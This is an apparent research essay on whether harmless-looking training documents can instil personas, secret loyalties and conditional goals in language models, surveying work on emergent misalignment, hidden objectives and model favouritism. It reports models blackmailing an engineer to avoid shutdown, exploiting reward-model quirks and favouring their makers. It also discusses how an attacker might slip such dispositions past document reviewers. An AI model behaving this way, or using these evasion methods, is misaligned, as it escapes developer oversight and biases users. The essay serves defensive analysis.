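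The researchers then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved like one of the three, and asked for its name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there were no replies. It could not identify the other two, and Axolotl's replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. The evidence is weak because only one of the six tests succeeded, and Pangolin was already GPT-4o's most common answer.

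A second experiment is more relevant to training data. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which a growing share of words began with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A model that had read the descriptions reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while a model that hadn't read them needed all seven. Reading about a character therefore made it easier to train the model to behave like that character.

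It is less clear that the model recognised its behaviour as Axolotl's. It called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate peaked after two rounds and later fell below where it started, while the model's behaviour kept moving towards Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues note that the model may have been forgetting the earlier documents. They also propose a simpler mechanism than reasoning, in which training stores a chatbot's name and its described behaviour close together, so that one brings up the other.

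A reviewer of the experiment's documents would see descriptions of a character and later examples that need only resemble that character slightly. The descriptions can appear openly because fiction and reference works are full of them, and an answer in which a third of the words begin with a vowel is hardly suspicious in English. However, Imran and colleagues' descriptions stated both the name and the behaviour of an AI assistant. If the behaviour were unusual enough, many reviewers would call such texts revealing by the working definition above.

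### When scattered documents add up

The clearest successes all used concepts that the model had before fine-tuning (Paris, caution and simple arithmetic), so the documents only had to point to them. The lighthouse keeper is promising in this respect because novels and memoirs have made the type familiar. A character with an arbitrary set of traits that nobody has written about would be much harder to convey. Even when a concept is familiar, a model can infer a similar but more familiar one, as when it inferred Istanbul rather than Ankara. The keeper might therefore come out as a generic old sailor.

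Invented links are a more serious obstacle. Suppose one document says that the assistant follows the customs of a society called the Lamp Room, and another says that members of the Lamp Room distrust weather forecasts. Both are harmless, but based on the evidence from Balesni and colleagues, a model that must answer immediately would probably not connect them. A hundred documents that each show an assistant being slightly sceptical of forecasts would be more likely to work, because each one teaches the same disposition. This suggests that plans in which each document is meaningless without the others are the least likely to succeed through training alone.

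The number of examples matters too, but the published figures give little indication of the minimum needed. Treutlein and colleagues used 5,045 documents per city and 1,500 flips per coin, and did not try to minimise either number. The calculation for coins shows that any learner needs at least 122 flips, and real models presumably need more. All of these training sets also contained only relevant documents. In a pretraining corpus, the fragments would be scattered among unrelated documents, which could weaken their effect. Treutlein and colleagues add that the greater variety of such a corpus might instead help a model to generalise.

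Written reasoning weakens the second of these obstacles most. The models that could not link Russ to Showing in a single step did so reliably once they could write "the person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". They had learned both facts in training, and once they had written Hay's name, they could read it and recall where Hay was born. Most leading models now reason in writing before they answer difficult questions. A deployed model can therefore still combine facts that training left unconnected when a question calls for both.

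Written reasoning also gives the defender another chance to catch the conclusion, because a monitor can read it. That chance is smaller with a model like Astra, which can take several steps without writing any of them down. It may also disappear in later models, because developers often train new models on the written reasoning of older ones. A transcript that links Russ to Showing puts both facts in one document, so a model trained on it could learn to make the connection without written reasoning, although neither of the original documents revealed it.

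Reasoning at run time works only if something prompts the model to recall the fragments. The question about Russ's spouse names Russ, which cues the first fact. A request for a soup recipe contains no cue for the Lamp Room, so the model would have no reason to infer what the society's members think of forecasts. A disposition has to affect behavior across many situations, most of which contain no such cue.

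## Personas

A character has its own way of doing almost everything, so a persona can affect a model's behaviour in situations that contain no cue for any particular training document. This makes personas the most promising targets for someone who can use only harmless documents. Documents that identify a known character may also lead the model to adopt traits that none of them mentions, including some that a reviewer would have rejected.

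### Traits that nobody has to mention

Suppose the training documents D never mention some trait t. A learner that follows Bayes' rule gives the trait the probability

P(t | D) = Σ P(t | c) × P(c | D),

where the sum runs over every character c that the learner considers possible. Each term multiplies the chance that the character has the trait by the probability of the character given the documents.

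Suppose documents about brass polish, tide tables and solitary breakfasts make it 90% likely that the character is an old lighthouse keeper. If 80% of old keepers and 20% of other people distrust weather forecasts, the learner's probability that this character distrusts forecasts is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, even though none of the documents mentions one.

This approach saves more documents when the bundle of traits is larger, because the ten or twenty facts that can pick one person out of a million are enough whether that person has twenty known opinions or two thousand. But it doesn't help with a trait on which the remaining candidates differ. If only half of old keepers distrusted forecasts, a model certain that the character was an old keeper would still give only a 50% chance that the character distrusted forecasts. The attacker would then need documents about forecasts, the kind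 a reviewer is most likely to catch.

The formula describes what a learner believes about a character in its documents, but it doesn't explain why a model would start to behave like that character.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that they credit largely to earlier writers. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about real people, fictional characters and machines, and to do this well it has to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and the model answers users as that character.

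On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. In the strictest version, fine-tuning applies Bayes' rule to infer which character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong.

The main support for persona explanations is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though the code contained nothing about either. A competent and ethical assistant would rarely slip security holes into a customer's program, so training on these examples makes the model more likely to adopt a malicious character, who would behave badly in other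 matters too.

A variation on the experiment provides better evidence than the original. If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. An obliging character would also write insecure code on request, so the examples no longer suggest malice. Developers add such requests to training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading.

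Evidence also comes from models' activations. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B and found that the directions for personas emerged early and stayed stable. Personas therefore exist before fine-tuning, which can select among them.

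Emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn a broad disposition from documents that don't describe it. Training on insecure code, for example, can change how a model talks about unrelated subjects. A reviewer who knows programming would reject such code as harmful, but the effect doesn't always need harmful examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that produced it with purely aesthetic preferences.

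Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One extreme possibility is that the model is like an operating system, a neutral simulator whose only goals are those of its characters. The other is that it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. Between these extremes, the model might have a simple routing mechanism that chooses among characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

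Suppose developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a liar. Or it might learn to simulate two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It would normally answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system deceives its users. This kind of deception is not among any character's traits, so the argument from personas gives no reason to think that individually harmless documents could teach it.

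In one experiment, post-training also changed how a model wrote the user's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. The model completed the user's sentence with the outcome that selected the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views could explain this.

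### Five targets and what the learner must know

A famous person seems to be the easiest persona to teach. The model must already have learned who the person is, which facts distinguish them and what else is true of them, and it usually has for anyone with a long encyclopedia entry. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested ten historical figures, including Darwin, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Biographical facts in the prompt could evoke a figure without naming them, and adding more facts made this more reliable. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time.

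However, the model adopted the role only superficially. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then objected that many experts disagree. The fine-tuned model stood by the belief only 14% of the time. They also used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the score of false claims that excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

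A longer procedure, which also trained the model to reflect on itself in character, raised the first figure from 14% to 62%. How firmly a model holds a persona therefore depends on both the training method and how much the model has learned about the character. The researchers kept a system prompt describing the character in place when they tested the fine-tuned models, so the results don't show whether the persona would last without that prompt.

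If the persona is an obscure person, the learner may have little to add to the documents. If it has read only three sentences about a village organist, identifying her adds at most what those sentences contain. It may also mistake her for someone better known, much as GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul instead of Ankara. It would probably fill the gaps with what it knows about organists and villages. That is enough if the attacker wants a mild, churchgoing manner, but if the attacker wants her unusual views on tuning, the documents have to include them.

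A model has no learned bundle of traits for a newly invented character. *Personality Latents* (2026) points out that a written profile can convey only what its author thought to record. The model can still have learned each trait separately, and it may extend those traits to new cases. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution for a new assistant character and had another model write short first-person comments in the character's voice. They inserted these into 51.4 million pretraining documents, about a tenth of the total. After matching post-training, a model with 3 billion parameters chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model, although the comments had not addressed those dilemmas.

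So a model can learn an invented character well enough to apply its values to new problems. But the comments stated those values openly and cited articles of the constitution. A reviewer who read one of the comments would see that somebody was writing a character for a model, so these documents are revealing under the working definition.

Documents can convey the outlook of a past period more easily than the persona of a particular person, because they don't have to single anyone out. Thousands of Victorians may fit the documents equally well, and most will share the common assumptions of their time. The model must know which beliefs and phrases belong to the period, and old books contain many examples of both. Marks and colleagues mention that training a model on archaic bird names made its Assistant persona more like someone from the nineteenth century.

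Sturgeon and colleagues also tested five generic characters from past periods. They compared false claims that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that those people would have rejected. For all fifteen characters, both prompting and fine-tuning lowered the probe's score less for the false claims people believed than for those they would have rejected. The model had taken on the outlook of a particular time rather than a general tolerance of falsehood. The main alternative explanation is that the model adopted the persona of a modern author of historical fiction, who could have written the same sentences while knowing about DNA.

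To learn a bare trait such as caution, a model needs only the concept of it. Gemma already had that concept, so training on safe choices could make it more cautious in general. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that faint evidence of a trait can be enough. The paper used generated short stories in which one person helps another and the helper's body language suggests a dislike of spreadsheets. The helper never states this dislike and gives good advice about spreadsheets. Two language models screened out any story whose narration stated the preference. After fine-tuning on 4,000 stories that passed this check, Kimi-K2.6 was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone in difficulty.

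Any one of these stories would pass review, since fiction is full of people who dislike their work. But each story shows some of the objectionable trait itself, so the attacker depends on the reviewer tolerating it in small amounts. An attacker who teaches the trait through a famous person can leave it out of every document.

### How far a persona spreads

A persona counts as a disposition only if it appears beyond the topics and settings of its training documents. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured its spread across topics in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter users, on one topic such as medicine, and tested them on others such as cooking. If p is the share of answers that show the persona on the training topic and q the share on a new one, then approximately

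Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the persona and the two topics. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, for example, a persona that appears in 50% of answers on the training topic would appear in 31% of answers on the new one. If its share on the training topic rose to 84%, its share on the new topic would rise to 54%.

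For each pair of topics, nearly the same line fitted all the models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's behaviour from the other four, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as OLMo-3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine. The other models' slopes for that pair ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

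A developer could therefore often use a persona's frequency on the training topic to estimate how far it has spread, but would first have to work out which persona to look for. Changing the usual training settings, such as the learning rate, reduced the spread mostly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice, but flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that flattering and fabricating characters showed up more strongly on new topics than an evil one. If this holds more widely, the traits that look mildest to a reviewer may also spread most easily.

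Getting a behaviour to spread across settings is harder. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a shared default persona, which influences its behaviour in every setting, and local personas that particular system prompts activate. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins in every answer), fifteen system prompts and two base models. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

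Training had narrower effects when the prompt's persona was further from the default one in the model's activations before training, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The goblins spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some more distinctive prompts they tended to stay confined to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested this relationship by training a playful persona to respond more like the default one. When the model then learned flattery under the playful prompt, the narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

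The possibility that a model would learn to be Satie in texts like these and an ordinary assistant everywhere else complicated the comparison with re-identification. These results give some indication of how much that possibility matters. A model that learns a character in an unusual setting may show it only in that setting. Fragments that resemble the assistant's everyday conversations are more likely to change its default character, and they also look more ordinary to a reviewer.

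A model may acquire only part of a persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when these three models were asked a set of questions ten times each, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security-advice model to 97% and the legal-advice model to 92%.

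The first three models seem to have acquired both a villain's behavior and a villain's self-image, while the others seem to combine a villain's behavior with a good assistant's self-image. The persona selection model doesn't predict which of the two will result. An attacker who relies on a persona's traits being learned together may therefore get only some of them, and an auditor who relies on models' self-reports could miss half of these cases.

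### Reading about a character and speaking as one

The training examples in all of these studies of spread were answers in the assistant's own voice. Vetter and colleagues tested whether ordinary writing could have the same effect. They identified internal features that cause misaligned behaviour in four open models, then searched a million web pages for those that activated these features most strongly. Many of these pages were about villains, domination or manipulation, and others were merely sarcastic.

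The researchers cleaned up the most relevant pages, paired each with a suitable prompt and fine-tuned three models on 500 or 1,000 of these pairs. At most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% of the answers were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on 1,000 of the new pairs made up to 11% of answers misaligned, with few incoherent ones. This is clearly more than with the human-written pages, but well below the 17–35% from standard datasets for emergent misalignment.

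The subject matter also contributed. Pairs based on the selected pages made 10.4% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random pages at the same setting. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the new pairs worked better because they read like an assistant's answers or because a language model had phrased them. All three models were already assistants, so the experiment doesn't show what the same pages would do in pretraining.

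Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. Teaching a persona would then take two steps. Training on pirate novels would teach a model what pirates are like, but the assistant would gain a pirate's disposition only in the second step, when training on pirate-voiced answers to recipe questions teaches the model that the assistant is a pirate.

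Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining. First-person comments helped a smaller model follow the constitution, while third-person comments had little effect. The larger model improved on moral dilemmas only if the answers used in post-training matched the character from pretraining.

*Story Imprinting* notes that its results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the spreadsheet stories are third-person stories about human beings. However, a language model wrote the stories, and they entered training as the assistant's replies to requests for a story. The helpers in them also resembled the assistant. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant picked up the bee habit more often than the crow habit. The villains on Vetter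 and colleagues' web pages are very unlike a helpful assistant, which may partly explain why those pages had so little effect.

Training on documents about a character also has a strong effect when the character is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They told each finished model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had generated documents about AIs in similar situations for only some of these scenarios.

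| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios they didn't cover and survived post-training. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The documents about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect, and after post-training the model trained on those did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two options is a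 crude test of character. Their method also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment.

The second row matters most for document-by-document review. Removing ordinary web text about AI lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so text that nobody had planted was already shaping the assistant's character. Such texts are common, and a reviewer has no reason to reject, for example, a film review about a disobedient robot. Because they are about AIs, they can supply both a character and its link to the assistant. This route works only for characters that AIs in fiction and news reports often have, since a document about an unusual one, such as a household AI that talks like a lighthouse keeper, would stand out.

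How easily someone can teach a persona in fragments therefore depends on which documents they can supply. Someone who can only publish web pages can describe a character, but has to rely on stories about AIs, or on the character's resemblance to the assistant, to make the model adopt it. Adding answers to the fine-tuning data avoids this problem, because those answers are already written in the assistant's voice. Each answer needs only a slight trace of the character, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly.

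## Allegiances

A persona affects how a model behaves towards everyone. An allegiance singles out one party, the principal, for whose sake the model acts. It has up to five parts:

- knowing who the principal is
- knowing what serves the principal's interests
- being disposed to serve them
- judging when to act
- keeping quiet about the allegiance

A secret loyalty is deliberate and undisclosed, and it requires everything on this list. An agent that openly negotiates the price of a used bicycle for a buyer needs everything except silence about whom it works for. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains models to protect the party they represent, supports dividing even this open loyalty into separate ways of controlling information. The agent has to work out which facts would hurt the buyer and share the rest, because telling the seller nothing would protect the buyer's top price but prevent a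 purchase.

A model's general knowledge may already include who the principal is and what serves its interests, and judging when to act depends largely on general competence. The disposition to serve the principal has to come from training. Concealing the allegiance usually has to be trained too, because developers train assistants to be honest. Most of the disagreement about harmless documents concerns whether they can produce the disposition to serve.

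### Liking, favouritism and loyalty

A model that likes the Marigold café names it when someone asks for its favourite café. A model that favours the Marigold recommends it over an equally good café across the road. A model that is loyal to the Marigold does whatever helps the café. If the café's oven is broken for a week, the first two models keep praising and recommending the café, while the loyal one sends people elsewhere until the oven is fixed, because customers who can't get food leave bad reviews. When a user asks for help with a letter about parking on the café's street, the loyal model steers the letter towards whatever suits the Marigold.

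*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested whether ordinary coding models favour the services of the company that provides them. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google's services by 19 percentage points in direct answers and by 39 when it worked as an agent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.5 and 7. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite was biased against Amazon's services by 14 points in direct answers.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed their own company, after allowing for how favourable each model's answers were in general and how damaging each story was. A score of 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about a model's own company and wholly unfavourable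 ones about the rest. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear favouritism. A user would not notice a bias of this size in normal conversation.

The study covers only one kind of behaviour, so it can't show whether these models are loyal in the fuller sense. It also doesn't establish the cause. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have intended the favouritism, that it may be a side effect of training, or that a model may have developed on its own the goal of protecting its maker's reputation. It could be a side effect, for example, of training on employees' internal writing, which may be unusually positive about the company. If so, documents that nobody wrote to influence a model have already produced favouritism towards a particular company.

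### Must the documents be about the principal?

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a forum post from 2026, argues that reviewers have a better chance against loyalties than against ordinary backdoors. The argument has five premises:

1. A loyalty has to work in situations that the training documents don't cover, so the model must learn to represent the principal, understand its interests and apply them to new cases.
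2. Teaching this probably takes many more documents than linking a trigger to a fixed output, for which 250 were enough.
3. The more documents an attacker needs, the more chances a content filter has to catch one.
4. The documents must include material that identifies the principal and presents its interests favourably.
5. Such material is likely to look at least as suspicious as the documents that install a backdoor.

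Whether extra documents give a filter extra chances to catch one depends on why documents get past it. If its misses are independent, a filter with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching any given document will catch at least one of 250 about 22% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 about 99% of the time. But if it passes favourable café reviews because its criteria don't exclude them, it will pass 5,000 as readily as 250. Catching one may not help much either, since nobody investigates a single discarded review. A reviewer who keeps totals, however, is more likely to notice 5,000 favourable reviews than 250.

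A commenter on the post objected to the claim about what the model must learn. If someone tells a capable model in one sentence that it is secretly loyal to a well-known organisation, it can play the part without further training. It has already learned what the organisation is, roughly what the organisation wants and how a secretly loyal agent would behave, because its training data describes many advertisers, influencers and disloyal employees who push a hidden interest. Training would only have to point the model to this role, which the commenter expected to take fairly little data.

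The post's author conceded that the word "learn" was imprecise, but stood by the conclusion. A model can know exactly how a loyal agent would act without being disposed to act that way. The author thinks that producing this disposition through training data alone is the hard part, and that it is an open empirical question how much harder this is than installing a trigger. The post had also acknowledged that its case that a loyalty needs more data is stronger than its case that each document is more suspicious.

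The commenter's point weakens the claim that the documents must describe the principal's interests. If the principal is the Louvre, a harmless example, the documents don't need to explain what is good for the museum, because any large model has already read about its visitors, its loans and its leaking roof. But the documents still have to make loyalty to the Louvre a better explanation of the model's answers than the alternatives, the most serious of which is ordinary helpfulness. When a tourist asks where to see the *Mona Lisa*, a loyal model and a helpful one both recommend the Louvre. The difference is clear only when serving the museum is bad for the user. For example, the Louvre is a poor recommendation for someone with a bad knee and one free hour in Paris, and a reviewer can reject that answer on its merits without suspecting any loyalty.

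The documents could also include ties, where two museums would suit the user equally well and the answer names the Louvre. Each such answer would pass review, but many of them together could teach a model to favour the Louvre in ties. Whether the model would then serve the museum at a user's expense depends on how it generalises, and no published experiment seems to have tested this.

Documents can convey a liking in an even less obvious way. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that Draganov and colleagues (2026) passed on a liking for an entity through text they had screened to remove mentions of it. However, a model can like an entity without knowing what would benefit it, looking for chances to help it, or putting its interests ahead of a user's. The post calls the gap between liking and strategic loyalty large and leaves open whether similar methods could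 bridge it.

### Objectives that researchers have installed

In the clearest example of researchers training a hidden objective into a model, the training documents openly described what the objective favours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They invented dozens of quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained the model on documents that reported these quirks as findings. They then trained it to act on some of the quirks, and it also began to act on others that had appeared only in the documents.

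The documents taught the model which answers the reward model would rate highly, and the later examples gave it the disposition to produce them. Anyone who read one of the documents could learn about some of the reward model's quirks, though not necessarily that somebody wanted a model to exploit them. In a later test, the auditors who uncovered the model's objective had access to the training data, while a team that saw only the model's answers failed to uncover it.

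No published experiment since then seems to have installed a comparable objective without documents or examples that reveal it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a narrow loyalty with examples that named the principal. They found that a program reviewing the data could pick out these examples, and that the loyalty took more examples to train than a fixed trigger. This supports the view that loyalties need more data, but because the examples named the principal, the experiment can't show that naming it was necessary. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, since that may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

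The closest results to an allegiance from documents that don't reveal the disposition involve simpler dispositions. Gemma became more cautious after training on safe choices that nobody had labelled as safe, and Kimi picked up a dislike of spreadsheets from short stories. Both dispositions affect what a model chooses, but neither involves working out what would help someone else.

### How far explanation carries

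An attacker who has to hide the aim of the training also can't explain it, and explanation makes training much more effective. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

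The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, a rate that had taken some 85 million tokens of the earlier kind of example to reach. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, not far below its starting level.

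These experiments taught good conduct rather than a hidden loyalty, so their percentages don't apply here. But they suggest that showing behaviour without reasons is a weak way to teach a broad disposition, even when the examples closely resemble the test. An attacker could supply a false reason. For example, the assistant in the documents might say that it recommends the Marigold because small cafés deserve support. This reason would pass review, but it would teach the model to support small cafés in general, including the Marigold's competitors.

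Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which gives some support to the commenter's view that knowledge accounts for much of the effect. Yet the models still gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models didn't fully identify with the character it wanted, even though it had described that character openly and often. This favours the post author's distinction between knowing and being disposed.

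### A famous principal and an obscure one

The documents can reveal less about the principal if the model's earlier training data already covered it. That data would include a great deal about the Louvre, for example, so an attacker would not have to supply those facts. Documents that mention the museum would also blend in with guidebooks, news and art history. The argument that teaching loyalty requires suspicious material about the principal is therefore weak when the principal is famous.

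A principal's fame mostly helps people who audit the finished model. The post points out that only so many governments, companies and powerful people are plausible principals, so defenders can list them and write tests for each. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also says that defenders can make use of the fact that a loyalty must have a specific principal. The list is less useful for screening training documents, because an ordinary sentence about the Louvre isn't suspicious even when the Louvre is on the list.

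The argument works better for the Marigold. A model can't be loyal to the café until some document introduces it. The commenter accepted a similar point about an invented union of pipefitters, saying that a model's actions on the union's behalf would be less predictable without further information. Still, the model can infer that a café wants customers, good reviews and cheap flour. Only unusual interests need their own document, such as the owner's secret wish to sell the café and move to the coast. The main risk for the attacker is that a café with six tables would stand out to anyone who counts mentions if it appeared in 5,000 documents.

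### A principal specified by role

An allegiance can also be to whoever fills a certain role, such as "the company that made me". The documents then don't need to name the principal, because the model can work out who that is from the information it has about itself.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that a model's preference for a company can depend on which model it is told it is. They asked models to assign each of a list of pleasant and unpleasant words to one of two names. A version of GPT-4o that received no information about its identity showed no clear preference between its own name and those of its rivals. When the system prompt said that it was ChatGPT, its answers favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time. When the prompt said that it was a competing model, this fell to 10%. Models told that they were Kingo, a fictitious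 model, preferred its equally fictitious maker, Ramp AI.

The preference also affected advice. The models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, some of which were connected to the identity in the prompt. The ratings favoured the connected option an estimated 66% of the time, and an instruction to be neutral hardly changed this. These tests used only the identities of real models. A single line in the prompt was therefore enough to produce some favouritism in advice when the identity was real, and a preference even for a company the models could not have read about. The tests don't show loyalty, because none of them examined whether a model would work out what its supposed maker needed and pursue it.

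Something similar happened by accident in July 2025. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked xAI's new model, Grok 4, for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, the model searched X for posts about the conflict by Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Its system prompt didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to consult sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

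A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The behaviour was less consistent than some accounts suggest. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that a deployed model would "systematically consult" one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. But Willison reports that Grok once searched for its own earlier statements instead and gave the opposite answer. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok compared both sides at length.

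Grok identified Musk as a principal and recognised a type of question on which his views might matter. It probably wasn't disposed to serve him, and may have borrowed his opinion because it had none of its own. Anyone who opened its reasoning could also read the search. Its behaviour was therefore not a secret loyalty, and xAI says nobody intended it. If that is right, two well-known facts, a question that prompted the model to connect them and a tendency to side with its maker were enough to make it look up Musk's views, without any document telling it to do so.

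A reviewer who searches training documents for the names of likely principals would miss an allegiance to a role, such as the model's maker. An outside attacker would gain little from such an allegiance, because the benefit goes to whoever holds the role. Those who run AI companies are best placed to exploit it, and Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a risk because they can often override security controls. An auditor can test the finished model for this allegiance by changing the maker named in the system prompt and checking whether the model's preferences change with it.

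## Conditional goals

An auditor who changes the maker's name in a test prompt can expose an allegiance only if it shows up in ordinary tests. An attacker may try to avoid this by teaching an aim that the model pursues only under some condition. Such a conditional goal has three parts:

- the condition, which makes the aim active
- the aim, which is what the model then tries to bring about
- the link that connects them

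The cooking assistant that steers users towards cheap recipes when they mention the end of the month is an easy case. Any large model has already learned what the end of the month is, what saving money means, and part of the link between them, since many people run short before payday. If the assistant should instead favour cheap recipes when a user mentions a lighthouse, the condition and the aim are just as familiar, but the documents have to supply the whole link.

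A document in which a user mentions a lighthouse and the assistant replies with a recipe for lentil soup would pass review. The assistant's goal is harder to convey, because the document shows only what the assistant did, and many goals could explain that.

### Behaviour fits many aims

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Researchers describe what the agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty they called degeneracy. One of these functions assigns zero to everything, which makes every behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin,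 but this is a rule of thumb that the observations don't justify. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the difficulty remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

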